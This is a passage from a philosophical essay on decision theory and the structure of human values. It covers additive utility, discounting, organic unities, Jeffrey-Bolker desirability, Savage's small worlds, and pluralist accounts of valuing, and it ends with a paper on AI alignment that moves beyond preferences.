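ranks the lists correctly. Debreu's theorem also needs some technical conditions, and Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, states it for a rich array of combinations. For two features, strong separability isn't enough, and a more demanding condition called double cancellation takes its place.

When the features are fine-grained and small changes in them make small differences to the total, the total is fixed except for its zero point and unit. This answers the ordinalists a second time, without using gambles. But the resulting scale need not be the VNM scale. An agent whose VNM utilities are sums must be indifferent between a coin toss that brings her both of two good things or neither and a toss that brings her one or the other. Someone who wants to be sure of getting something will prefer the second toss. She may still rank all sure futures by a sum, so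 for her the parts add up on Debreu's scale but not on the VNM scale. Weirich cautions those who think of utility as strength of desire that the theorem shows that a sum fits the agent's preferences, but doesn't establish that her desire for a whole is as strong as her desires for its parts combined.

Additivity would explain how someone could have preferences about futures she has never considered. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. An arbitrary utility function needs a number for each combination, but an additive one needs at most 20 numbers, one for each answer to each question. She can have those 20 without having thought about most of the combinations.

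### Liking a feature and being glad to hear of it

A feature's contribution, the number it adds to the total, can differ sharply from the expected utility of learning that the future will have that feature. In the table, a large flat contributes 3 and a small one −1. Suppose that 80% of the large flats the tenant might get are suburban and cost £800, and the other 20% are central and cost £600. Their totals are −2 and 4. If she learns only that her flat will be large, her expected utility is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8. If all the small flats are central and cost £600, her expected utility on learning that her flat will be small is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. She should therefore prefer to learn that her flat will be small, even though a large flat contributes more to the total.

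If she came to believe that most large flats were cheap and central, the same news would please her. The contribution would still be 3, because it compares flats that are alike in everything else she cares about. So on the view that parts have terminal value, a person who wants to know her ends should look for contributions, because the value of the news also depends on her beliefs about which features tend to occur together.

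### Adding up over time

A future can also be divided into periods of time, such as days. For a hedonist who cares only about her own pleasure, we can describe each future by listing how much pleasure she has each day. If her preferences are strongly separable, Debreu's theorem lets us write the value of a future as a sum over days, though the function from pleasure to value may still differ from day to day.

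A further condition, stationarity, ties the days together. Take any two futures, delay both by a day, and put the same first day in front of each. Her preferences are stationary if this never changes which one she prefers. Since a delay leaves every comparison as it was, it can only rescale the values, and each further day of delay rescales them by the same factor again. The utility of a future then has the form

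U = V(p₁) + δV(p₂) + δ²V(p₃) + …,

where p₁ is today's pleasure, p₂ is tomorrow's, and δ is a fixed positive number. Economists call this exponential discounting when δ is below 1. With δ = 1/2, a unit of value tomorrow counts for half as much as one today, and a unit the day after for a quarter. With δ = 1 it makes no difference when pleasure comes, and some philosophers think this is the only rational attitude to one's own life.

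Many people's preferences are not stationary. Someone may prefer 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefer 11 units in five days to 10 in four. If her attitude to time stays the same, in four days she will want the smaller, earlier pleasure that she now hopes to pass up. People who watch television today and plan to exercise tomorrow are in this position, and this inconsistency looks like a defect.

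Other departures seem harmless. A person who likes an occasional glass of wine wants one tonight only if she didn't have one last night. Her preferences are neither stationary nor separable across days.

### Leaving out the past

A complete future starts now, but people also care about things that have already happened. Ranking futures therefore gives the right answer only if it agrees with a ranking of whole worlds, past included. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, gives an example in which the two rankings agree. John cares only about being healthy and being wise. He will be wise whatever he does, but he will be healthy only if he exercises. A world in which he exercises has the value of his health plus the value of his wisdom. His wisdom adds the same value to a world in which he doesn't exercise, so he can leave it out when comparing the two. He can also leave out the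 whole past, because nothing he does now will change it.

An agent who knows the past can always compare worlds that share it and call the result a ranking of futures. If the future is separable from the past, she gets the same ranking whatever the past was, so she doesn't need to know it. Separability can fail when past and future goods complement each other. If someone received one glove yesterday and can't remember which, she can't say whether she would now prefer a left glove or a right one. But the past can affect the value of the future without making separability fail, as in Weirich's example of a tennis professional who enjoys tennis more because of her past training. Her enjoyment lies in the future, so a ranking of futures reflects it.

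Someone who wants to be the first king of Antarctica is a harder case, because whether becoming king tomorrow would satisfy him depends on whether Antarctica has had a king before. Weirich replies that the description of an act's consequences can include facts about the past, and that their value is then independent of the rest of the past. "He becomes the first king" and "he becomes the second king" are therefore different consequences, and if the man doesn't know the history, he assigns a probability to each. The reply seems right, although it means that the description of a future can contain facts about the past.

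Someone who can rank sure futures without knowing the past may still need to know it to rank gambles over those futures. Weirich imagines someone who always prefers more apples to fewer, but cares less about extra apples when she has many bananas. The number of bananas never changes how she ranks quantities of apples, but it may change which gambles on apples she accepts. The bananas can stand for the past and the apples for the future.

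### When the whole differs from the sum

Moore believed that parts of the world are good in themselves, but he denied that we can find the value of a whole just by adding up the values of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, his example is consciousness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and consciousness of something dull may have none, but seeing the beautiful object is very good. He called wholes of this kind organic unities.

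A part can be essential to such a whole and still be worthless by itself. Moore compares inferring that an essential part must have value of its own to concluding that each of two stones is two because together they are two. A worthless but essential part has no terminal value, but it isn't a means either, because the same whole could never exist without it. A good could exist without its means if the laws of nature were different.

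The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Moore's view as a formula. If two things have values a and b by themselves, the whole they form is worth a + b + c, where c is the value of their combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unseen object and the consciousness are worth 1 each and that c is 8. The object then adds 1 to a world where nobody sees it and 9 to a world where somebody does. It improves both worlds, so ranking them with and without the object doesn't reveal the extra 8. A choice between gambles might reveal it, because a coin toss for both things or neither has an average value of 5, while a toss for one or the other has an average value of 1. But someone could also prefer the first toss because she enjoys risk.

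Moore thought that wickedness and suffering are both bad, but that the suffering of a wicked person as punishment makes the whole less bad. Again with invented numbers, let wickedness be worth −10, suffering −3 and their combination +5. Wickedness with punishment then totals −8, so it ranks above wickedness alone at −10. Without the +5 for the combination, it would total −13 and rank below.

| | No suffering | Suffering |
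|---|---|---|
| Not wicked | 0 | −3 |
| Wicked | −10 | −8 |

Suffering makes the future worse in the top row and better in the bottom row, so even weak separability fails, and no fixed contribution for suffering could reproduce this ranking.

Moore insisted that a part keeps its own value in every whole. Others hold that the part's value changes with the whole, so that deserved suffering is worth +2 instead of −3. Both views give the same totals. But if deserved suffering were simply good, the right response to it would be joy alone, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a mixture of satisfaction and sorrow is more fitting. Moore's test would also no longer give a fixed result for a part whose value changes with its surroundings.

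### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman imagines two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if the moments of each life add up to the same total well-being, he expects most people to think the first life is better.

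Discounting can't account for this. Suppose one life has nine periods in which well-being rises from 1 to 9, and another has nine in which it falls from 9 to 1. Both add up to 45, so they tie when δ is 1, and the declining life ranks higher when δ is below 1. The improving life ranks higher only when δ is above 1, which means the person wants good things to come late. Velleman doubts that people want this. He thinks a politician who knew only that he would have ten successful years, and could have them in his thirties or his fifties, would probably be indifferent. The politician would care whether the success came at the end of a long climb or just before a collapse.

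Velleman explains this by saying that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Ten bad years of marriage may be followed by divorce and a happy second marriage, or by a happy marriage to the same person. The bad years are equally bad at the time, but in the second case they become the foundation of the happy marriage. If Velleman is right, how well a person is doing at a moment may depend only on that moment, as the LessWrong entry requires, but what the moment contributes to her life also depends on what happens later.

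Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes a defense of adding. Upward trends usually have good effects, and perhaps we can't help responding to those effects even when an example rules them out. This explanation is plausible for the simple contrast between rising and falling lives. It seems less plausible for the marriages, where the later years are equally happy by stipulation and people may still prefer to have made the first marriage work.

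### Equality between people

The parts of a future also include different people's lives. Suppose someone cares about her own pleasure and that of three friends, and prefers everyone to have the same amount. She ranks (2, 2, 2, 2) above (2, 2, 2, 8), and (8, 8, 8, 8) above (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether she would rather the fourth person had 2 or 8 therefore depends on how much the others have. That violates weak separability, so no sum can represent her preferences.

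A sum can express a milder concern for equality. If we add the square roots of each person's pleasure, (10, 10, 10, 10) scores about 12.6 and (0, 20, 0, 20) only about 8.9. An extra unit of pleasure adds less the more a person already has, but the amount it adds doesn't depend on how much anyone else has.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem rules out even this milder concern if the numbers are the people's own VNM utilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the VNM conditions, that the ranking of societies does too, and that two options are equally good when everyone is indifferent between them. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between (0, 20, 0, 20) and (20, 0, 20, 0). Each person has an expected utility of 10, so everyone is indifferent between the toss and (10, 10, 10, 10), and the toss is as good as the equal society. The two unequal societies are presumably as good as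 each other, so the toss is also as good as either of them. Therefore (0, 20, 0, 20) is as good as (10, 10, 10, 10). Anyone who thinks the equal society is better has to give up one of the assumptions. The assumption about indifference looks the weakest, since all four people can be indifferent to a toss that is certain to leave two of them with nothing.

### Choosing different parts

Someone who thinks the value of a future is the sum of the values of its parts can answer many of these cases by saying that we picked the wrong parts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that if a person wants something for its own sake, more of it should always be an improvement when everything else she cares about stays the same. If more of it isn't an improvement, the list of parts must have left out or misdescribed something she wants. For example, the occasional wine drinker wants a glass of wine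 after an evening without one, and a person who dislikes swings in her pleasure wants steadiness as well as pleasure.

The answer works best when the new part is only slightly larger than the old one. Enjoying another person's suffering seems worse than the suffering alone, which is puzzling if pleasure is always good. Heathwood reports a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that "being pleased" is too unspecific to have any value, and that only being pleased about something in particular is good or bad. We can accept this and leave all the other parts of the future as they were.

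If the shape of a life matters, the parts must be much larger, each a whole life, but the values of different people's lives can still be added. If equality also matters, those values can't be added, and all the lives must be treated as one part. If an agent also cares how those lives relate to everything else she values, the only part is the complete future. The claim that value comes from adding up parts is then true of every possible ranking, because there is only one part.

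Keeping the small parts and listing steadiness or equality as extra features has the same result. These features can't vary freely, because the amount of pleasure on each day determines how steady the pleasure is. It makes no sense to ask whether more steadiness would be better with every day's pleasure unchanged, so Debreu's theorem, which assumes that features can be freely recombined, no longer applies. Moore's c raises the same difficulty. If every combination of parts may have its own correction c, any ranking can be written as a sum, so the parts explain the ranking only if a few corrections are enough. Ten yes-or-no features could need a separate correction for each of their 1,024 combinations, and finding those corrections would require ranking the complete futures first.

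## The view that value belongs to propositions of any size

The values assigned to small parts of a future may need so many corrections that only complete futures will do, but nobody can survey a complete future. Perhaps value does not belong only to things of one size. Someone can hope for a dry afternoon, a lottery win or the end of a war without dividing it into parts or tracing its consequences to the end of history. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a version of expected utility theory that starts from attitudes like these.

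Jeffrey's agent assigns a number, which he called desirability, to any proposition she considers possible, such as "it rains" or "I win the lottery". Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so "it rains" covers a vast number of ways the world could go. The agent also assigns every proposition a probability.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the rule with the example of a picnic that will take place in one of three parks. Suppose a guest likes Alder Park and Buckeye Park equally. Hearing that the picnic will be in one of those two is as good for her as hearing that it will be in Alder Park, not twice as good, so utilities don't add up across alternatives as probabilities do. If she prefers Alder to Buckeye, the value of "Alder or Buckeye" lies between the values of the two parks, at a point that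 depends on how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks Buckeye is very unlikely, the news is almost as good as hearing that the picnic will be in Alder.

Jeffrey's rule makes this exact. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B),

where P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that one of the two is true. With plain probabilities instead, any very unlikely proposition would get a utility near zero, however good or bad it was.

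Suppose someone wants to win the lottery so that she can travel the world. For her, winning and travelling has a utility of 10, and winning without travelling has a utility of 0. She thinks that if she wins, she will travel with probability 0.9. The proposition "I win" covers both cases, so its utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If an illness lowered the probability of travelling to 0.2, "I win" would have a utility of only 2, even though the utilities of the two cases would not change.

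The 10 can be an average too. Perhaps travelling with her sister is worth 12 and travelling alone is worth 2, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging over all three possibilities gives 0.72 × 12 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, which is again 9. Yudkowsky treated it as a type error to put an expected utility where a utility belongs. Jeffrey's theory has only one type, and the agent can stop dividing possibilities into smaller ones wherever she likes.

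### Basic and derived desires

Because the rule combines belief with desire, we can sometimes work out a belief from utilities. Suppose a walker assigns a utility of −3 to rain, 2 to no rain, and 0 to "it rains or it doesn't". The 0 must be the average of the other two utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so her probability for rain is 0.4.

This seems to conflict with David Hume's view that what a person wants is independent of what she believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that Hume meant basic desires. Wanting a hammer is a derived desire if it comes from wanting to hang a picture and believing this takes a hammer. Wanting a headache to stop is usually a basic desire. A person's basic desires can stay the same while she wants to go to a party, stops wanting to when she hears Bob is coming, and wants to again when she hears about the free beer.

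To find the basic desires in Jeffrey's theory, we look for propositions that settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. Schwarz calls them concerns. An agent does not care how a concern comes true, so every more detailed version of it has the same utility. Suppose someone cares only about being free from pain and being admired, and that each is all or nothing. She then has four concerns, with these utilities:

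| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 5 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | −5 |

These four numbers do not depend on her beliefs, but the utility of "I am in pain" does. If she expects to be admired with probability 0.5 whether or not she is in pain, pain has a utility of −2 and no pain has 2.5. But suppose she is an athlete who expects to be admired with probability 0.9 if she is in pain and 0 if she is not. Pain then has a utility of 0.4 and no pain has 0, so she would be glad to learn that she will be in pain. Her basic desire to avoid pain hasn't changed, because she still prefers the top row in each column of the table.

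Concerns can be much less detailed than the term "complete futures" usually suggests. Someone whose only basic desire is that a particular stranger in India is happy has just two concerns, "she is happy" and "she isn't happy".

Schwarz also observes that derived value is broader than instrumental value. The utility of "the picnic is in Alder or Buckeye" derives from the utilities of the two parks, but a picnic in one or the other is not a means to a picnic in Alder. Similarly, "no pain" in the table gets its utility from the two concerns in its row because it is what they have in common, not because it brings about either of them. So if only complete futures have terminal value, it doesn't follow that everything smaller is a means, since some smaller things matter because of the futures they consist of.

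### Savage's acts, states and consequences

Savage's 1954 theory, which economists know much better, separates the objects of belief from the objects of desire, whereas Jeffrey treats both as propositions. In Savage's theory, the agent has beliefs about states, which are features of the world she doesn't control, and desires about consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

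In *Savage's Omelet*, Jeffrey retells Savage's best-known example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl when her husband offers to finish the omelette. He must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
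| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists three conditions for such a table. The act and the state together must determine the consequence, the value of a consequence must not depend on the state, and the probability of a state must not depend on the act. Choosing whether to buy health insurance can violate the last two, because a sum of money may be worth more to someone who is ill, and an insured person may take less care of her health.

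We can try to meet the second demand by describing consequences in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day, so the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over all acts, meaning every way of assigning consequences to states. These include an act that yields lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold, which is impossible.

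The difficulty is worse when outcomes are complete futures. Each future includes its own weather and everything else the agent cares about, so most assignments of futures to states would be contradictory. VNM lotteries avoid this contradiction because they attach probabilities directly to outcomes, but they can still be impossible. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather.

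Jeffrey's theory does not need such acts. As Bradley explains, rain is a state to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who dances for it, so Jeffrey treats both states and consequences as propositions. For him, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and she considers only what she thinks might follow from making it true.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could list consequences in full. He called a simplified decision, such as the omelette, a small world, and he called the decision with everything included the grand world. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* quotes Savage's two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, one can always look before leaping.

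The consequences in a small world are usually gambles themselves. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these outcomes are.

A simplified description of a decision can therefore lead to a different choice than a fuller one. Suppose someone with a 10% chance of falling ill is considering health insurance, and describes the consequences only by how much money she would have.

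| | Good health | Poor health | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Don't buy | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |

It looks as if she shouldn't buy it. But she arrived at the 2 by imagining a year on a low income, and forgot that she would be unable to pay for treatment. If the future in which she is ill and uninsured is worth −5 rather than 2, not buying has an expected utility of 8.5, and she should buy.

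If all her utilities obey Jeffrey's rule, the two analyses must agree, because the number in each cell is already an average over every more detailed outcome it covers. The rule tells her what that number ought to be, but it doesn't help her notice that she has forgotten the treatment. Savage had a similar complaint about his own account of small worlds, that nobody could check it without taking the grand world much too seriously.

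The choice of world can also matter to other theories of rational choice. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) examine a rival to expected utility theory that allows for risk aversion. They find that the same model yields a preference for risk on one natural grand-world description of a well-known set of gambles. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, instead gives rules for revising utilities and probabilities when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities.

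Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences. On this view, analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. This adds to the suspicion that people have no definite ranking of complete futures that a small world could misrepresent. The insurance example doesn't refute Shafer, because the buyer can see her mistake by comparing her table with a slightly fuller one, without ever needing the fullest one.

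### Bolker's theorem

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences among propositions can also yield utilities and probabilities. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must meet two further conditions.

- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each.
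- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse. No two of the three can be true together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same must hold when any other such proposition replaces C.

Impartiality concerns a test of whether A and B are equally probable. If C is better than both and A is less probable than B, then C makes up a larger share of "A or C" than of "B or C", so "A or C" should rank higher. Impartiality ensures that the result doesn't depend on which C is chosen. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom is "there because we need it". Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" and compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry. Averaging is easier to accept, and weaker than the VNM independence condition, because the agent never has to mix propositions in proportions she doesn't believe in.

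Bolker also assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without it. The agent therefore ranks no smallest propositions, and so no complete futures. Broome concludes that no proposition has a utility independent of the agent's beliefs, which seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends the assumption on the grounds that we can always divide a proposition by how some coin would land. If the woman in Schwarz's example doesn't care about the coin, "no pain and admired" has a utility of 5 however the coin lands and however likely heads is. So Bolker's theorem doesn't need complete futures, but it leaves room for concerns.

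The drawback is that preferences determine the numbers less tightly than in the VNM theorem, where only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. Suppose someone's holiday may be sunny, cloudy or wet. Both pairs of columns below fit her preferences.

| Proposition | Probability (first) | Utility (first) | Probability (second) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 4/3 |
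| Sunny or cloudy | 3/4 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 4/7 |
| Cloudy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sunny or wet | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloudy or wet | 3/4 | −2/3 | 5/8 | −4/5 |
| Wet | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |

Both give the same order and obey Jeffrey's rule. But in the first, sun and rain are equally likely, and sunny is as far above cloudy as cloudy is above wet. In the second, sun is three times as likely as rain, and the gap between cloudy and wet is three times the gap between sunny and cloudy. In general, if we set U to 0 for whatever is certain to be true, we can replace U by aU/(cU + 1) and multiply each probability by cU + 1, as long as a and every cU + 1 are positive. Here a is 1 and c is 1/4.

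Comparisons between differences in utility, which stay the same under every change of VNM scale, can therefore change here. They become fixed again if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Joyce fixes them by adding conditions on the agent's judgments about which propositions are more probable, and he thinks preferences alone shouldn't be expected to reveal her beliefs. Economists who want to infer both beliefs and desires from choices have less reason to welcome this result.

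### Demski's case against utility over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses this framework to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a possible world is a physical configuration of the universe, and a computable function gives each world a utility. If an agent cares about beauty, her utility function has to detect it in an arrangement of particles. Demski prefers to attach utilities directly to whatever the agent can think about, which includes tables as well as quarks. He finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

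His main example is a button that someone can press. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. Suppose a computer reads a world as an endless list of days, with a 1 for the day she presses the button and a 0 for every other day. If the list is all zeros, the computer never finishes looking for a 1, so it can't compute the utility of that world.

The agent can still compute an expected utility from her probabilities, without ever evaluating an infinite list. Suppose she gives 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Her expected utility starts at 0. After one day without pressing, her probability of ever doing so falls to 1/3 and her expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. She would do best to press the button at once.

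A critical review posted with the essay replies that this depends on convenient probabilities. Suppose she presses the button on the day a randomly chosen computer program halts, if it ever does. Anyone can follow the program day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that she will ever press. Demski later explained that he had combined separate points. Beliefs and utilities can both apply directly to events, and someone who accepts this will find it less strange if the underlying function on worlds is uncomputable.

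The first points seem stronger than the one about computation, but they count mainly against treating complete futures as physical worlds. If a complete future needs to specify only what the agent cares about, it can include beauty directly. It can also include whether she ever presses the button, which makes the utility function trivial to compute.

### An agent who is part of the world

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, support Jeffrey's framework for a different reason. An agent is part of the world she reasons about, so they think a theory should let her have beliefs about everything she can consider, including herself. They also think it shouldn't make her rank what she thinks impossible. Savage's theory fails both requirements, because his agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts and has to rank acts she thinks impossible,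 such as making a coin toss decide whether there is a nuclear attack. In Jeffrey's framework, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, and she can leave whatever she is certain won't happen out of her ranking.

Treating acts like any other proposition can lead to choices that most people think are wrong. Broome describes a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, who thinks very much as she does. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose the player thinks her twin will do the same as she does with probability 0.9. By Jeffrey's rule, acting nicely is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But most people think she should act nastily, because she has no influence on her twin and gets more by acting nastily whatever her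 twin does.

Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory is sound as a theory of valuation, even if it fails as a theory of decision. The player would have good reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely. Herrmann and colleagues also separate Jeffrey's framework from the rule for choosing, and note that we can combine the framework with a rule that counts only what an act would cause. This seems right, but it means that desirability isn't instrumental value, because desirability also counts what an act merely indicates.

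### Whether there is a final level

People who think that only complete futures have terminal value can reply that we seem to evaluate consequences separately from their likelihood. A patient considering an operation, for example, can dread a result while thinking it improbable. Jeffrey's agent can make the same separation, but only relative to some way of dividing up the possibilities, and each part may itself be uncertain. Introspection doesn't settle the matter, because someone choosing between an evening at the piano and an evening with friends may just imagine each one and feel drawn to it, without separately assigning it a value.

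The more serious difficulty is explaining what makes a desire basic if there is no final level. Schwarz's answer depends on the agent having concerns. If every proposition, however specific, divided into a better and a worse one, she would have none, and every utility she assigned would depend partly on her beliefs. Bradley is ready to accept something like this. He doubts that people have any preferences that nothing they learned could change. Most of us want to be wealthy and attractive, for example, but not if others would envy us enough to kill us. He adds that maximizing expected utility doesn't require unchangeable preferences, only that preferences among acts fit the values of their consequences.

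A defender of complete futures can use the same examples, because wealth and beauty are only parts of a future, and once a future is completely specified, there is nothing more to learn that could change its value. Broome also considers complete possible worlds plausible candidates for outcomes. From the propositions in Bolker's theorem, we can even construct ideal points that behave like complete worlds, and a utility function on those points whose averages match the desirabilities. But this construction starts from the agent's attitudes to ordinary propositions, so it gives no reason to think that those attitudes came from a ranking of worlds.

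## The view that human values are not a ranking

The three accounts so far all describe what a person cares about by how highly she ranks things, but they differ on which things she ranks. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to start from rankings, because preferences come from values. On their view, someone who knew all of a person's preferences might still not know what she valued or why.

The philosopher Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her close friendship with Eve. Suppose Nora gets the same offer and turns it down. A ranking of her preferences over futures would place keeping Eve above getting the money. That ranking would be the same whether Nora refused because she loves Eve, because she finds selling a friend contemptible, because she expects more than a million dollars' worth of fun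 from Eve's company, or because people would talk.

### Ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson developed this view in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Piper (1996) explains in *Making Sense of Value* that, for Anderson, to value something for its own sake is to have a set of favourable attitudes towards it. Love, respect and admiration are different sets, each with its own standards for what a person notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who love their children are proud when the children do well, alarmed when they are in danger, and ready to rescue them. Piper adds that parents who felt the pride but only regret or indifference at the danger would not really value their children.

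These ways of valuing can call for different conduct even towards one person. If Eve wants to leave a secure job for a risky one, Nora may want to argue against it out of love, but her respect for Eve is a reason to leave the decision to her. Nora may also admire a violinist, which gives her a reason to go to his concerts but not to ask how he is sleeping. Saying only that she values Eve more than the violinist would leave out most of the difference in how she values them.

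Anderson also thinks it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things in them. This reverses the order of explanation in the view that terminal value belongs to complete futures. Nora wants a future in which Eve is well because she cares about Eve. On this account, Nora values Eve for Eve's own sake, and Eve is a person, not an outcome that an action could make more likely.

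Anderson goes further, claiming that someone values a thing only if she expresses this in ways that others could recognize by shared social norms. Piper objects that people can hide their affection or express it badly. In a television advertisement she describes, a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a jewel box containing a ceramic pin with a clown's face. He may love her despite the poor choice of gift. Anderson says that a society without suitable norms should invent them, but this assumes that people can value things before the norms exist. The objection seems to defeat the social requirement, but not the claim that there are different ways of valuing. It also gives another reason to separate valuing from choosing, since hidden affection may never show up in a choice.

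### Whether valuing a friendship means promoting it

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against what he calls the teleological view of value. On that view, only states of affairs have value, and the only response value calls for is to bring those states about or preserve them. Someone who ranks futures and tries to make the better ones more likely appears to hold this view. Scanlon finds it plausible for pleasure and pain, but he thinks a person who values friendship has reason, above all, to be a good friend, by being loyal, staying in touch and spending time with her friends. A man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship.

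In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka (2006) replies that the teleological view can agree, given three assumptions. Friendship consists mainly in caring about the good things in a friend's life. Because friends share a history, those things have more value from each friend's point of view than the same things in a stranger's life. Caring about a good thing is always worth less than the thing itself, perhaps a quarter as much.

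Suppose that, from Nora's point of view, some happiness is worth 8 if it is Eve's and 4 if it is a stranger's, and that concern for someone's happiness is worth a quarter as much as the happiness itself. Nora's concern for Eve's happiness is then worth 2, and one stranger's concern for another's is worth 1. A betrayal that destroyed both Eve's happiness and Nora's concern for it would remove 10. If we ignore any happiness it brings them, a new friendship between two strangers would add 2 (1 for each stranger's concern). Nora would therefore need to create more than five such friendships to outweigh the betrayal. A VNM ranking can include this partiality, because it is Nora's own ranking.

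Hurka acknowledges that the priority is not absolute, so in this example six new friendships would outweigh the betrayal. He can block that result by adding a constraint, such as a rule against lying to or cheating a friend even when doing so would have the best results. The teleological view permits such constraints as long as they don't come from values. But a ranking of futures can then guide Nora only within the constraints, unless the outcomes include her own acts.

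We can also remove the partiality by asking whether Nora may destroy one friendship between strangers to create two others. Hurka expects some people to say no because they think friendship calls for respect as well as promotion. He thinks they may be right, but that friendship can't settle the question. If friendship consists in the right attitudes to good things in someone's life, we can't say what it involves until we know whether those things call for respect or only promotion. This seems correct. It means that a ranking with suitable weights can match most of a good friend's choices, but that we need some understanding of friendship to find the weights.

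### Thick concepts

"Loyal" is a natural word for Nora's refusal. It describes her as standing by Eve to her own disadvantage, and it praises her for this. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which evaluates a person positively and describes them as willing to face risk. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate with little or no description. "Cruel" and "dignified" are also thick, because each describes a particular way of being bad or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about how the evaluation and the description combine, and about whether the evaluation is part of the concept at all.

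"Better" and "prefers" are thin terms, with little descriptive content. Someone who knows that Nora refused the money out of loyalty can make a good guess about what she would think of reading Eve's private letters, but would have little idea if they knew only that she thought it better to refuse.

### Building a preference from reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) starts from this view. The paper concerns AI systems that learn what people want by observing their choices, but much of its argument is about people. A preference for one option over another may represent a disposition to choose the first, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons, which include desires, judgments and commitments, and that we need thick concepts to describe these reasons.

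A defender of utility functions might treat each thick concept as one feature of an outcome, so that loyalty adds 5 to the outcome's utility and a million dollars adds 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but raise two objections. The first is that it assumes people can always trade their values off against each other, which is doubtful. The second is that thick concepts are too complicated to be simple features. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered it. Similarly, it is usually disloyal for Nora to reveal Eve's secrets, but perhaps not when she reveals one to a doctor because Eve is in danger.

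They propose a model with three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first, Nora applies each of her concepts separately. Loyalty favours refusing the billionaire, and financial security favours accepting. In the second, she weighs these verdicts against each other in light of her situation, and she may find that some options can't be ranked. In the third, she acts on whatever ordering she reaches. The model allows for habit, so she need not go through all the stages every time.

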